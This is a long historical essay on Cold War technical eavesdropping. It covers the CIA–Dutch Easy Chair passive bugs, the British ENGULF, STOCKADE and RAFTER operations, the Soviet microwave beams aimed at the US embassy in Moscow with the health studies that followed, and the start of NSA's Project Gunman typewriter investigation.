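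In 1959, Australian intelligence hid a SATYR device in a window frame before Soviet diplomats returned to their embassy. On Wright's advice, the Australians left the beam off for the first few months in case the diplomats were checking for one. Once the beam was on, the Australians heard papers rustling and a pen scratching, but nobody in the room ever spoke.

### The CIA's Easy Chair

The CIA took its research to the Dutch Radar Laboratory in Noordwijk through the Dutch security service, the BVD. Crypto Museum's *EASYCHAIR* dates the contact to 1954, but BVD files obtained by The Correspondent date the first request to 1952. The CIA told the engineers that the original bug had been found in an armchair, which gave the project its name, Easy Chair. They learned that it had been hidden in the Great Seal only after Lodge showed the seal at the UN.

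The CIA gave the laboratory one of its replicas in 1955, but the Dutch engineers could not make a reliable copy. They kept the idea of reflecting a beam and replaced the cavity with electronics. Their first experiments used 10 gigahertz, but building walls absorbed too much of the signal at that frequency, so they settled on 375 megahertz.

Late that year they built the Mark I, in which a diode converted part of the incoming radio energy into direct current to power a small transistor amplifier connected to a microphone. As the microphone signal varied, the amplifier changed the electrical load on the antenna and therefore the strength of the reflection. A good directional antenna made the beam strong enough to power the circuit, according to Crypto Museum's *EC Mk I*. The CIA ordered six portable sets after a demonstration in October 1956.

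The best-documented operation took place at the Soviet embassy in The Hague. In November 1958, the BVD learned that the embassy had ordered furniture, and it pressured the supplier to cooperate. On November 23, the team hid a prototype of the Mark III in the leg of a walnut desk. According to Crypto Museum, a coat of paint then blocked the one-millimeter microphone hole, and a BVD officer reopened it that night. The desk was due at the embassy on December 10.

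At first, the listeners could not reach the bug from their post in an attic. Thijs Hoekstra, who installed bugs for the laboratory, hid with a CIA officer in the back of a truck outside the embassy, and they aimed a transmitter at the wall. The Correspondent reports that they heard the ambassador laughing. The engineers then improved the system, and the operation continued until June 1959, less than a year before Lodge condemned Soviet bugging at the UN.

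Crypto Museum gives the distance to the attic as about 125 meters on one page and about 250 on another. Doubling the distance cuts the received power by a factor of 16. Crypto Museum's *EC Mk III* describes a system with up to 40 watts at about 378 megahertz and antennas with a gain of 50, which gives them an effective receiving area of about 2.5 square meters. If the bug's radar cross-section was half a square meter, a plausible value for its half-wavelength antenna, the radar equation gives a received power of about 65 billionths of a watt at 125 meters and 4 billionths at 250, before any losses in the walls.

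Even at the shorter distance, the transmitter would have sent out about 600 million times as much power as came back. Because the outgoing and returning signals had the same frequency, the engineers built a component called a duplexer to separate them.

The team also tried to bug the Chinese embassy in The Hague. After an employee there died, Hoekstra and a BVD officer walked in during the police investigation and hid a device in a screen. The embassy then moved to another building, and the team never found the screen. The Soviets obtained at least one later Easy Chair device, a Mark V that Crypto Museum identifies in a Soviet file of captured bugs.

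A former BVD officer told The Correspondent that the Dutch devices did not work very well and that his service dropped them in the early 1960s. The CIA kept working with the laboratory for decades but lost interest in this kind of bug. In 1965, the engineers finally produced a reliable cavity microphone by driving it with pulses. Crypto Museum shows prototypes of the 360 and 1,100 megahertz versions.

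By then, the United States and the Soviet Union had accused each other of bombarding embassies with radio signals, and some staff had reportedly become ill. The beams were also easy to detect. The Soviets developed a receiver that fitted in a briefcase and could warn people in a meeting that somebody was aiming a radio beam at the room. The CIA turned instead to bugs with their own power supply, which needed no strong beam.

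### From speech to data

The Great Seal bug picked up speech and other sounds in a room. It did not tap the data inside a machine, and it could reveal a document's text only if somebody read it aloud. But the method also works for signals other than sound, because anything that changes an antenna's electrical properties in step with a signal can put that signal on the reflected beam.

Easy Chair had already replaced the moving membrane with a transistor circuit that responded to a voltage from a microphone. If the voltage comes from a keyboard or a video cable instead, the reflection carries data. Later devices in an NSA catalog used this principle. *CTX4000* (Schneier, 2014) reproduces the catalog's entry for a portable radar unit.

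## British collection from embassy cipher machines, 1956 to 1963

In Operation ENGULF in 1956, MI5 and GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, recovered the daily settings of a cipher machine in the Egyptian embassy in London by listening to a clerk set it. In Operation STOCKADE, from 1960 to 1963, they read the French embassy's telegrams from traces of plaintext on a cable. In Operation RAFTER, from 1958, MI5 searched for Soviet agents by picking up faint signals from their radio receivers.

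Peter Wright, the scientist behind the SATYR bug, worked on all three operations and described them in his memoir *Spycatcher* (1987), which the British government tried to suppress. Most later accounts repeat his, so their agreement does little to confirm his story. *Breaking the Code*, Anderson's review of a book about the memoir, lists the same three operations, as does Crypto Museum's biography of Wright.

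### How a Hagelin machine works

The Egyptians used a machine designed by the Swedish engineer Boris Hagelin. Crypto Museum does not name the model, but a common one, the C-38, shows how such machines worked. The US Army used a version of the C-38 called the M-209.

The C-38 has six wheels with 26, 25, 23, 21, 19 and 17 positions. Each position has a pin that the clerk can make active or inactive. For every letter of a message, the machine reads one pin on each wheel, and the active pins move some of the 27 bars on a rotating drum. The number of bars that move is the key for that letter. If A is 0, B is 1 and so on up to Z, which is 25, the machine computes

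ciphertext = (25 + key − plaintext) mod 26

where "mod 26" means the remainder after division by 26. With a key of 3, the letter R (17) becomes 25 + 3 − 17 = 11, which is L. The recipient's machine applies the same formula to L and gets R back.

All six wheels then advance one position, so the next letter gets a new key. Because the wheel sizes have no common factor, the wheels return to the same combination only after

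26 × 25 × 23 × 21 × 19 × 17 = 101,405,850 letters

The sending and receiving machines need the same settings. The pins, and the small lugs that link the bars to the wheels, take a while to change. The wheels' starting positions are quicker to set, because the clerk turns each wheel by hand to the position on his list.

### ENGULF and the sound of the wheels

Wright says the Egyptian clerk reset the wheels each morning before sending any messages. *Book Review*, an online essay on the memoir, also says that British intelligence listened as the operator set up the machine at the start of the day. A wheel clicks each time it moves one position, so a listener can count the clicks to tell how far it has turned.

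To work out where the wheel stopped, the listener also needs to know where it started. He could calculate this from the previous day's traffic, since the wheels advance once per letter. Suppose the 17-position wheel began the day at position 5 and the clerk processed 400 letters. The wheel made 23 full turns plus 9 steps and finished at position 14. If the listener hears six clicks the next morning, the wheel is at position 3 if the clerk turned it forward, or position 8 if he turned it backward.

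Knowing the starting positions of even a few wheels would have helped the listener a great deal. The table shows how many combinations remain on a C-38 as the listener identifies more wheels, and how long it would take to try them all at an assumed one per second.

| Wheels identified | Combinations left | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 101,405,850 | 3.2 years |
| 26 | 3,900,225 | 45 days |
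| 26 and 25 | 156,009 | 43 hours |
| 26, 25 and 23 | 6,783 | 1.9 hours |
| 26, 25, 23 and 21 | 323 | 5 minutes |

To try a combination, an analyst deciphers the first few letters of an intercepted message and checks whether they make sense. To allow for a possible miscount of one click in either direction on each of three wheels, he has to try 27 times as many combinations, or 183,141. This would take about two days, still far less than three years.

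The example assumes that the analyst already knows the pins and lugs. A C-38 has 131 pins, which allows 2¹³¹ arrangements, far too many to try. The clicks of the turning wheels do not reveal which pins are active, so on this type of machine GCHQ would have needed to learn the pin settings through ordinary codebreaking or from another source before it could use the microphone to finish breaking the cipher.

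The microphone also had to be in the cipher room because, as NSA analysts found, machine noise was of little use from outside. Wright says MI5 used the cipher room's own telephone. The Post Office, which ran Britain's telephone system, arranged a fault on the embassy's lines, which gave a repair crew an excuse to go in. The crew altered the telephone so that its microphone stayed on while the handset was on the hook. The sound then traveled out on the embassy's own line, so nobody had to enter again.

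The Post Office was used to tapping telephones. Every major telephone exchange had a special room for placing taps, according to passages from Wright's memoir reproduced in the blog post *Spycatcher's Relevance in 2014* (Eden, 2014). Major Albert Denman, who ran these rooms, would sometimes install a tap before a warrant arrived if MI5 got one as soon as possible. Wright says Denman was terrified that the public would find out.

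### What Britain read during the Suez crisis

Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the Suez Canal Company on July 26, 1956. Britain and France secretly planned an invasion with Israel, which attacked on October 29. Wright says ENGULF let Britain read the cipher of Egypt's London embassy throughout the crisis. Egypt broke off diplomatic relations during the war, but its ambassador and his staff were still in London on November 8, two days after Britain agreed to a ceasefire, so the timing is consistent with his claim.

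Wright singles out one message describing a meeting in Moscow between the Egyptian ambassador and the Soviet foreign minister. It reported that the Soviets intended to mobilize aircraft for a confrontation with Britain. Wright believed that the alarm this caused in London did as much as anything to make the prime minister withdraw.

This probably overstates its effect. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, had openly threatened Britain on November 5, so ministers did not need a secret source to know that Moscow might intervene. They also faced a run on the pound, and the United States would not help until the fighting stopped.

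According to Wright, Soviet technicians swept the Egyptian embassy for bugs, found the altered telephone and left it in place. He guessed that they wanted Britain to read the Egyptian messages and take the Soviet threat seriously. If he was right, the Soviets could have used the tap to pass on a bluff.

Other evidence shows that GCHQ was doing well against Middle Eastern targets but does not mention the microphone. On September 20, 1956, the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, wrote to GCHQ's director to praise its material on the region. That material could have come from radio interception and ordinary codebreaking. NSA's *The Suez Crisis* (1988), a partly declassified history, says that the invasion surprised the United States and that US and British signals-intelligence cooperation was never seriously at risk. It adds that the United States depended on British help of some kind, but NSA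 blacked out the details.

### STOCKADE and the French cable

In STOCKADE, MI5 and GCHQ tapped a cable that carried the French embassy's enciphered telegrams, without needing to enter the embassy. Crypto Museum describes the source as compromising emanations on the cipher machines' cables, although DeYoung summarizes Wright as saying that Britain "bugged" the embassy, which suggests a hidden microphone. The Post Office was again the obvious partner because it owned the telegraph network. According to DeYoung's summary, it also shared part of its headquarters with a permanent MI5 team that intercepted mail.

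An ordinary tap would have recovered only the ciphertext. At a typical European telegraph speed of 50 pulses a second, each pulse lasts 20 milliseconds and most of the signal lies below a few hundred hertz, so equipment built to read telegrams can ignore higher frequencies. The brief spikes from relays reach far higher frequencies. A broadband tap records a wide enough range to capture both the pulses and the spikes, and an engineer can then filter out the pulses and examine the spikes. The CIA had found plaintext on a cipher machine's signal line in much the same way in 1951.

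Wright says GCHQ first found traces of plaintext from a low-grade cipher, which the French used for less sensitive messages. His team then noticed a second, much fainter signal from the high-grade cipher on the same cable. The high-grade machine probably stood close enough to the low-grade one to induce small currents in its wiring.

The method had two advantages over ENGULF. GCHQ did not have to recover a new setting every morning, because it read the plaintext directly. It could also read messages in both directions, since the embassy's machine produced plaintext when it deciphered an incoming telegram. In the passage Eden reproduces, Wright says Britain read the French high-grade cipher "coming in and out" of the embassy for nearly three years.

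Britain first tried to join the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, during these years. It applied in August 1961, and France's president, Charles de Gaulle, vetoed its entry in January 1963. Wright says that the Foreign Office monitored every French move and that the foreign secretary regularly received word-for-word copies of de Gaulle's cables. Wright admitted that de Gaulle had decided to keep Britain out and that no amount of intelligence could change that.

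Britain also gave the Americans information from the French embassy about France's independent nuclear force, according to DeYoung. Wright claimed that the Americans had their own bug in the French embassy in Washington. MI5 tried to put a listening device in the West German embassy in London, but failed.

Britain and the United States had earlier worried that French ciphers were too weak to keep the Soviets from reading French messages. A joint plan in NSA's files called for urgently replacing the French foreign ministry's insecure systems, starting with a loan of about 20 Allied cipher machines. But better ciphers would not have prevented STOCKADE if the new machines also leaked.

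Crypto Museum says STOCKADE ended in 1963 but gives no reason. The veto alone does not explain it, because French policy still mattered to Britain. The French could have removed the faint high-grade signal without ever discovering the tap, by installing a better filter or a new machine, or by moving the two existing machines further apart.

### RAFTER and the receivers that gave themselves away

Soviet agents in Britain received orders by shortwave radio, often as strings of numbers that they decoded with a one-time pad. Anyone could hear the broadcasts, so they did not reveal who was listening. RAFTER instead used the very weak radio signals that most receivers give off, a leak many radio owners already knew about.

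Angelicchio, in *Agent Hazard in the Super-Het*, an article in a CIA journal, explains why. A superheterodyne receiver, the standard type, converts every station to one fixed frequency, where it can amplify the signal more easily. To do this, it generates its own radio signal in a circuit called the local oscillator and mixes it with the incoming one. The oscillator usually runs above the station by the amount of the fixed frequency:

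oscillator frequency = station frequency + fixed frequency

The standard fixed frequency in American sets was 455 kilohertz. When an agent listened to a station at 3,000 kilohertz, the set's oscillator therefore ran at 3,455 kilohertz, and some of the oscillator's signal escaped through the air or along the power line.

Listeners had complained about whistles from their neighbors' sets since the early days of these receivers. In 1934, US regulators set limits intended to keep the interference tolerable at 100 feet. Angelicchio also describes how the British Post Office sent vans to find households with unlicensed radios or televisions, and how American survey companies drove around to count the sets tuned to each channel.

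MI5 applied the idea to espionage in the spring of 1958, according to the University of Warwick's *Peter Wright and MI5 begin "Operation Rafter"*, a page by the historian Richard Aldrich. A team that knew the frequency and time of a Soviet broadcast could calculate the oscillator's likely frequency, search for its signal and drive toward the source. But the agent's radio might use a different fixed frequency, and cars, televisions and other people's radios caused interference.

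Wright says MI5 could narrow the search by transmitting a strong signal on the frequency an agent was listening to. The signal disturbed his receiver and slightly changed its oscillator's tone, while a receiver tuned to another station did not react in the same way. MI5 also used RAFTER to find out whether Soviet embassy staff were listening to the radio messages of the MI5 teams that followed them.

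RAFTER could be more useful once MI5 had a suspect. In 1960, MI5 was watching Gordon Lonsdale, a Soviet officer living in London whose real name was Konon Molody. Wright says MI5 set up in a neighboring flat and used RAFTER to learn when Lonsdale was receiving messages and on what frequency. At that range, the oscillator's signal was much easier to pick up than from a van. RAFTER did not reveal what the messages said, but GCHQ then knew which broadcast to record.

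Finding an unknown agent was much harder, so MI5 turned to aircraft. Angelicchio says a badly designed receiver could be detected from about two miles away on the ground and from up to twenty miles away in the air. An aircraft could therefore search up to a hundred times the area, but over a city it would also pick up far more ordinary radios.

The Royal Air Force provided Lincoln and Anson aircraft at first, but by 1961 two Vickers Varsities flew most of the missions. According to the University of Warwick page, which gives their serial numbers, the flights ended in 1963 after a review of signals-intelligence spending found them expensive and unproductive. That finding is the clearest independent assessment of any of the three operations.

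The same page says the CIA was dismayed in 1961 to learn that Britain had shared the technique with the FBI and the Canadians but not with the CIA. The technique also mattered to the CIA because a hostile service could use it to find the CIA's agents. Angelicchio advised the agents to listen at irregular times, move between locations, and run their receivers on batteries, well away from power lines. A better receiver helped most, because the signal from some transistor sets built for agents carried only a few inches, so a searcher would have had to be in the room already to detect it.

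## Hidden microphones and microwave beams at the US embassy in Moscow, 1953 to 1979

In 1964, American searchers found more than 40 microphones hidden in the US embassy in Moscow. Soviet transmitters nearby had also been aiming microwaves (radio waves of roughly a gigahertz and above) at the building for about a decade. American officials called these beams the Moscow Signal and argued about their purpose for decades.

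### Microphones, a grid and a mesh

Most officials worried about the conversations the Soviets had overheard, but NSA's specialists were more concerned about the embassy's cipher machines. A microphone in the right room could reveal a machine's settings, as the British had shown at the Egyptian embassy in London in 1956.

According to NSA's 1972 paper, besides microphones the searchers found a large metal grid buried in the cement of the ceiling over the State Department's communications area, with a wire leading away from it. Another wire ended in a very fine mesh of hairlike strands. Friedman asks what these objects were for but does not answer.

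The grid's position suggests it was meant to pick up signals from the machines below. It was close enough to catch even their short-range magnetic fields, and the wire could have carried the signals to an amplifier elsewhere. The grid may instead have been ordinary building work, since builders put steel mesh in concrete for strength and sometimes connect it to an electrical ground. Friedman gives no measurement of what the grid received and does not say where its wire went.

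The microphones could have revealed what the embassy's teletypes were printing. At fifty units a second, a teletype's clicks come about 20 milliseconds apart. A microphone that reproduces speech up to 4,000 hertz can follow changes that last about a quarter of a millisecond, so it records each click separately. The clicks also differ, so an analyst who has recorded the same model printing a known text can match the embassy recording against that one.

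Echoes cause an eavesdropper more trouble than a poor microphone does. Sound travels about 340 meters a second, so a click that bounces off a wall three meters away returns about 18 milliseconds later, just as the next click arrives. Acoustic tile absorbs these echoes, which is why it had helped the eavesdropper in NSA's tests.

Two microphones in one room would have helped further. A click reaches the nearer microphone first, by about 3 milliseconds for every meter of difference in distance. An analyst could use this delay to separate machines on opposite sides of the room, which would weaken the protection from running several at once. Friedman argues that the Soviets could have recovered plaintext or keys this way with microphones they had probably planted for speech, but he does not claim that they did.

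### The first beam

The State Department first noticed the microwaves in about 1953, according to *Microwave irradiation of the U.S. Embassy in Moscow* (1979), a staff report of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The date is uncertain because officials recorded little about the beam for years and lacked suitable equipment to measure it until the early 1960s. Draft press guidance in the State Department's *Further Approach on Moscow Microwave Signal TUMS* (1969) dates the beam only to the mid-1950s. By early 1963, the embassy had instruments that recorded the beam continuously.

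The beam came from the west and struck the rear of the building. Its frequency was usually between 2.56 and 4.1 gigahertz, and it was on about a third of the time. At its strongest point on the wall, it delivered about 5 microwatts (millionths of a watt) per square centimeter. American officials named it TUMS, for "Technically Unidentified Moscow Signal".

In August 1969, Ambassador Jacob Beam gave a Soviet foreign ministry official, Georgy Korniyenko, a diagram of the signal. It showed a beam from a nearby Soviet apartment covering the embassy's third to tenth floors. Korniyenko denied that anybody was aiming a beam at the embassy and attributed the radiation to equipment at institutes and laboratories in the area. He proposed that Soviet and American specialists measure it together, including inside the embassy.

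The State Department did not want Soviet specialists carrying instruments around its offices, and it expected the Soviets to turn off the beam during any test. Over the years, officials had considered and rejected jamming the signal, breaking off talks about new embassy buildings, and aiming a similar beam at the Soviet embassy in Washington. They could not prove that the beam was harmful or explain what it was for, so they told Ambassador Beam to complain again and reserve the right to raise the subject later.

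### The stronger beams of 1975

A different signal appeared briefly in 1973 and 1974, then returned in May 1975 and stayed. It came from the east, and the old beam soon disappeared. A similar beam from the south began later that year, in August according to the Senate committee and in October according to the State Department's *Release of Moscow Signal Fact Sheet* (1976). Officials called the new signals MUTS, for "Moscow Unidentified Technical Signals".

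| Period | Direction | Frequencies, gigahertz | Highest typical reading, microwatts per square centimeter | Time on the air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1963 to May 1975 | West | 2.56 to 4.1 | 5 | About a third of the time |
| May 1975 to February 1976 | East, then also south | 0.6 to 9.5 | 13 | Up to 18 to 20 hours a day |
| February to April 1976 | East and south | 0.6 to 9.5 | 5 | 10 to 20 hours a day |
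| April 1976 to January 1979 | East and south | 0.6 to 9.5 | 2 | 10 to 20 hours a day in mid-1976 |

The highest reading was 18 microwatts per square centimeter, with both beams on. Readings varied widely, even within a room, and were highest near the windows of some upper-floor offices.

Ambassador Walter Stoessel reported the new signal to the State Department in a 1975 cable, *Microwave RFI Detected at AmEmbassy Moscow* (RFI stands for radio-frequency interference). He recommended considering a protest if the signal's power exceeded the Soviet Union's own safety standard. But he recalled that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had answered an earlier complaint by claiming that somebody was aiming stronger signals at the Soviet embassy in Washington, and he suggested that the department check whether this was true.

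Secretary of State Henry Kissinger preferred to settle the matter privately with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. He told Dobrynin that "we are trying to keep the thing quiet" and joked that Dobrynin could give him a radiation treatment, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Records Detail Diplomatic Efforts to End Microwave Radiation*. Gromyko dismissed the complaint as an "imaginary issue".

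On December 17, 1975, President Gerald Ford wrote to ask the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to end the transmissions immediately. Ford conceded that the levels were below American safety standards but pointed out that they had sometimes exceeded Soviet ones. He also wrote that the beams might already have caused a serious health problem for one member of the embassy staff.

The Soviets reduced the power but left the beams on. By April 1976, the readings outside the window screens had fallen to 2 microwatts or less, which the State Department credited to the talks. Lawrence Eagleburger, one of Kissinger's senior aides, wrote that Dobrynin had delivered another note on June 26. Eagleburger took it to mean that Moscow would go no further unless the United States did "some things ourselves", which he did not specify.

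Jon LeChevet, a physicist who ran the State Department's work on the signal from 1977 to 1980, recalls in *Regarding Moscow Signal* (2022) that the Soviets agreed to stay at or below 10 microwatts. By his account, the level sometimes rose briefly to two or three times that, and fell again whenever the Americans complained. His figures are hard to reconcile with the committee's, which put the level at about 2 microwatts in those years and never above 18.

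### What the staff knew

For more than 20 years, the State Department did not tell embassy employees about the beams. Its medical office believed the beams were harmless and that knowing about them would only add to the strain of living in Moscow. In the 1960s, the department paid researchers to look for genetic damage in employees' blood and internally called the work the "Moscow Viral Study".

News organizations reported the radiation in 1972, but the department did not brief its staff until early 1976. Stoessel reportedly threatened to resign unless it did, as the former Moscow diplomat Jim Schumaker recounts in The Foreign Service Journal (2022). In February 1976, workers covered the embassy's windows with metal screens that let through about a tenth of the power.

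The secrecy left many employees suspicious of what officials told them afterward. One former resident wrote to The Foreign Service Journal (2022) that management described the regular blood tests and special window screens as precautions and insisted that nothing was wrong. Staff of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation concluded that withholding the information was "not defensible", whatever the health studies found. They thought the department had treated its employees as a doctor might treat patients he did not want to frighten.

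### When the beams stopped

According to the committee's staff, all radiation stopped in January 1979, reportedly because of a fire in one or more of the buildings that housed the transmitters. The halt was probably temporary. The committee published its account about four months later, too soon to know whether the signals would return.

The almost daily beams that the Americans had recorded since 1975 ended in 1979, but later evidence indicates that some microwave signals continued at the embassy. American officials kept mentioning the beams in memos during the 1980s, according to KSJD's *Long Before Havana Syndrome, the U.S. Reported Microwaves Beamed at an Embassy* (2021). *Zapping an embassy* (Reppert, 1988), an Associated Press article, reported in May 1988 that low-power microwave signals "continue to be detected" there. LeChevet puts their final disappearance no later than 1992.

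### What 50 milliwatts per square meter can do

A square meter contains 10,000 square centimeters, so the strongest reading from the original beam was

5 µW/cm² × 10,000 cm²/m² = 50,000 µW/m² = 50 mW/m²

If the beam covered an area 30 meters by 30, about eight floors high, at a uniform 0.05 watts per square meter, it would have carried 45 watts. The CIA used up to 40 watts in its Easy Chair operation against the Soviet embassy in The Hague, so the Moscow beam did not need unusual equipment.

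The Hague operation also gives a rough idea of whether the beam could have supported a listening device. With its antenna gain of 50 and a distance of 125 meters, the CIA's transmitter would have delivered about 10 milliwatts per square meter, before losses in the walls. The Moscow beam was five times as strong at the wall, but its frequency was much higher, and simple antennas for higher frequencies are smaller and collect less power. At 3 gigahertz, a half-wavelength antenna in the Moscow beam would have collected about 65 microwatts, against about 840 for the CIA's bug. That might have been enough to run a very low-power circuit, and a device like the Great Seal bug needed no power supply.

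The same levels could easily have jammed a radio receiver. The stronger signal of 1975 was noise spread over a wide band, with a typical maximum of 13 microwatts per square centimeter, or 130 milliwatts per square meter. An antenna with an effective area of a tenth of a square meter would have collected 13 milliwatts. Divided evenly over the band from 0.6 to 9.5 gigahertz, this is about 1.5 microwatts per megahertz. The unavoidable thermal noise in one megahertz at room temperature is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts, so the Soviet noise would have been more than 300 million times stronger. Even if the antenna had pointed away from the beam and received only a thousandth as much power, the noise would have drowned out a faint signal.

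The beam looks weak as a means of hurting people. The American safety limit for workers was 10,000 microwatts per square centimeter, 2,000 times the original beam's level of 5. The Soviet limit was 10 for workers and 1 for the general public. Senator Howard Cannon, the committee's chairman, wrote that the radiation had stayed within the Soviet limit for the public, but by the State Department's figures the original beam was five times that limit. Cannon may have meant the workers' limit, although the 1975 beams exceeded that too.

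The microwave beams were strong enough either to read hidden devices or to jam receivers, so their power does not show which the Soviets were doing. It only makes a straightforward attempt to injure the staff less likely.

### The health studies

The government's early research was inconclusive. In 1965, State Department doctors reviewed the medical records of 139 employees and 268 family members and found no pattern of disease, but they had no comparison group. The Moscow Viral Study then examined chromosomes in about 250 blood samples. Its director placed 43 percent of the exposed people in his higher-risk group, but also 38 percent of those tested before going to Moscow. Three outside geneticists rejected his conclusions, and one complained that his slides were poor.

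From 1965 to 1970, a military program called Project Pandora exposed monkeys to an imitation of the Moscow beam at 4 to 5 milliwatts per square centimeter, several hundred times the level at the embassy. The first lead scientist reported that after 11 to 21 days of exposure for ten hours a day, two monkeys got worse at tasks they had already learned. His successor could not confirm this. The first experiments had no control animals, and the equipment broke down so often that the faults themselves might have disturbed the monkeys.

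In 1976, a new study examined unusually high counts of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, among adults at the embassy. Their average count was 41 percent higher than that of Foreign Service staff in the United States. But employees who arrived after the screens went up had the same high counts as those who arrived before, and the counts fell sharply after August 1977 while the beams were still on. The study's director thought a microbe was the most likely cause.

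The best evidence comes from a Johns Hopkins University team led by the epidemiologist Abraham Lilienfeld. The researchers traced 1,719 employees who had served in Moscow between 1953 and 1976 and compared them with 2,460 who had served at eight other American posts in Eastern Europe. The other posts reportedly had no microwave beams, and their staff had passed the same medical checks and lived under similar strains. By the time of the study, 56 of the Moscow employees and 138 of the others had died. These totals were 47 percent and 59 percent of the deaths expected from general population rates, after adjusting for age.

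The ratio of 47 to 59 is about 0.8, so the Moscow group's death rate was about a fifth lower. With so few deaths, chance could account for the difference. A standard approximation gives a 95 percent range of about 0.58 to 1.09 for the ratio, so if the two groups were otherwise comparable, the beams probably did not raise overall deaths by more than about 9 percent during the period studied. The numbers were much too small for a similar estimate for any one kind of cancer.

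The researchers did find that men who had worked at the Moscow embassy had three times the risk of infection with protozoa (single-celled parasites). Moscow employees also reported more depression, irritability, memory loss and difficulty concentrating, but these complaints were most common among those least exposed to the microwaves. The researchers thought publicity about the beams might have contributed to the complaints.

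The study had two important gaps. Records of where people had lived and worked in the embassy gave only a rough idea of their exposure. The strongest beams ran from mid-1975 to early 1976, less than four years before the study ended in November 1978, so it could have missed illnesses that took longer to appear. The committee urged the State Department to keep monitoring the employees' health. Some employees sued the government, but the department's medical consultant said they all eventually withdrew their claims without receiving any money, according to The Foreign Service Journal.

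While measuring the Soviet beams, the Americans also found strong fields in the ambassador's office from the embassy's own emergency radio transmitter, which staff tested briefly each month. The transmitter's antenna was close to other electrical connections. Within a few inches of some fittings, the fields exceeded American safety limits, which the Soviet beams never approached. The embassy stopped using the transmitter until engineers could change the installation.

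### Reading hidden devices or jamming receivers

The Soviets had a good reason to jam the embassy if they believed that Americans inside were intercepting microwave communications in Moscow. LeChevet says that every US intelligence agency except one concluded this was why they did it. He does not name the exception, but he accuses it of promoting more alarming theories to pressure the State Department. As a former department official, he had an interest in that dispute, and he was writing more than 40 years after he took charge of the work.

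However, Stoessel's cable of June 1975 supports him. In it, Stoessel called the new signal the "most recent Soviet jamming attempt" and also referred to jamming by the original beam. He was writing to a small group of officials before the public controversy, so he had little reason to give them a cover story. According to Schumaker's article, the Soviets later gave the same explanation, which made many Americans distrust it. In 1969, though, Korniyenko had denied that there was a beam at all.

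The rival explanation is that the Soviets used the beams to operate or read devices hidden in the building. Its best-known supporter is Charles Gandy, an NSA engineer who surveyed the embassy in 1978, the year Americans found a hidden antenna in one of its chimneys. Eric Haseltine tells Gandy's story in *The Spy in Moscow Station* (2019). As Schumaker summarizes it, Gandy concluded that the microwaves activated passive bugs in the walls that were much more advanced than the one in the Great Seal. He thought the Soviets could also use the beams to recover speech from vibrating windows and pick up signals from ordinary electronic equipment.

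Gandy's theory was reasonable because the Soviets had already used a radio beam to read a bug in the ambassador's residence, and they had been able to build devices into the embassy before the Americans moved in. But some of the methods would have been difficult. If speech moves a window pane by ten billionths of a meter, the path of a reflected beam changes by twice that distance, which at 3 gigahertz is one five-millionth of a wavelength. To detect such a small change, the Soviets would have needed an extremely steady transmitter and a way to ignore every other moving object in the beam.

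The 1975 signals were noise spread over a wide band. Such noise suits jamming because it blocks many channels at once, so the jammer does not have to know which one the listener is using. It also makes a bug harder to read, because the small changes that carry speech are harder to find in a reflection that is already fluctuating. A collector could still compare the reflection with an exact copy of the outgoing noise, so the noise does not rule out Gandy's theory. The original beam, which was continuous and covered a narrower band, would have suited a bug better.

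The Soviets responded to the window screens by cutting the beams from about 13 microwatts to 2, another clue that they did not depend on reflections from a device behind the windows. A screen that passes a tenth of the power weakens a reflected signal on the way in and again on the way out, so only a hundredth remains. Together with the cut in power, this would have made a reflection about 650 times weaker. A service that depended on those reflections would have had every reason to raise its power.

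The screens would have mattered much less for jamming. If the Americans were listening with an antenna behind a window, the screen weakened the signals they wanted as much as the Soviet noise, so the ratio between them stayed the same. If their antenna was on the roof, the window screens had no effect. The reduction to 2 microwatts weakened the jamming but left it millions of times stronger than a receiver's own noise.

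The weekly schedule is less helpful for working out what the beams were for. They were mostly off at weekends, when families were still living in the building, so they were probably not meant to harm the residents. But the Soviets could have turned them off either because fewer people were talking in the offices or because fewer Soviet officials were using the communications they wanted to protect.

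In February 1976, eight months after Stoessel's cable, the CIA sent the State Department's congressional office a short paper on the beams, *Moscow Signal Activity*, which stated that "the purpose of this irradiation has never been understood." This may simply have reflected disagreement among the agencies. But officials preparing information for Congress also had a reason to be vague, because explaining that the Soviets were jamming the embassy would have raised the question of what the embassy was listening to.

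Jamming better explains the beams of 1975 and later. The case is weaker for the original signal, which the Americans barely measured during its first decade. The Soviets could also have used the same transmitters for more than one purpose. A device from the embassy walls that responded to the beam would have been direct evidence for Gandy's theory, as the captured cavity was for the Great Seal bug.

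## The typewriter implants found by Project Gunman, 1976 to 1984

In July 1984, an NSA technician in Maryland X-rayed an electric typewriter from the US embassy in Moscow and found a Soviet implant inside it. The implant detected most of the characters typed and transmitted them by radio. American inspectors eventually found 16 implants, 13 in typewriters from the embassy and 3 in those from the US consulate in Leningrad. The oldest had reached Moscow in October 1976. NSA called its search Project Gunman.

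Unlike the Great Seal bug, the typewriter implants had their own transmitters, so the Soviets did not need a radio beam to read them. They also captured text rather than speech, and did so before anyone could encipher it. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012) gives the fullest account. Maneki, a historian at NSA, used the agency's technical reports and interviews with people who took part.

### A warning from an ally

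In August 1983, NSA learned that an allied country had found a Soviet bug in equipment at one of its embassies. Crypto Museum's *IBM Selectric Bug*, which relies on a Russian news article, identifies the ally as France and the equipment as a teleprinter in Moscow. Maneki does not name the country and says only that the bug was not in a typewriter and was very different from those the Americans later found.

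NSA's director, Lincoln Faurer, sent analysts to examine the bug. They concluded that somebody without technical training could install it quickly, that the Soviets could control it by radio, and that most inspectors would miss it even if they took the equipment apart. Making the components required a large, modern industry, so the analysts assumed that the Soviets had made more than one. If the Soviets would go to such lengths against an American ally, they would surely do the same to the United States.

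NSA already had a poor opinion of the Moscow embassy's security. According to an in-house NSA history, a team it sent there in 1982 found cipher locks that did not work and alarms that made no sound.

Walter Deeley, who ran the agency's communications security, proposed replacing all the embassy's communications and data-processing equipment and shipping the old equipment to the United States, where technicians could examine it more thoroughly and the Soviets would be less likely to notice. Searching on the spot was also risky, because the Soviets had poisoned or otherwise injured foreign technicians who investigated bugs in their embassies.

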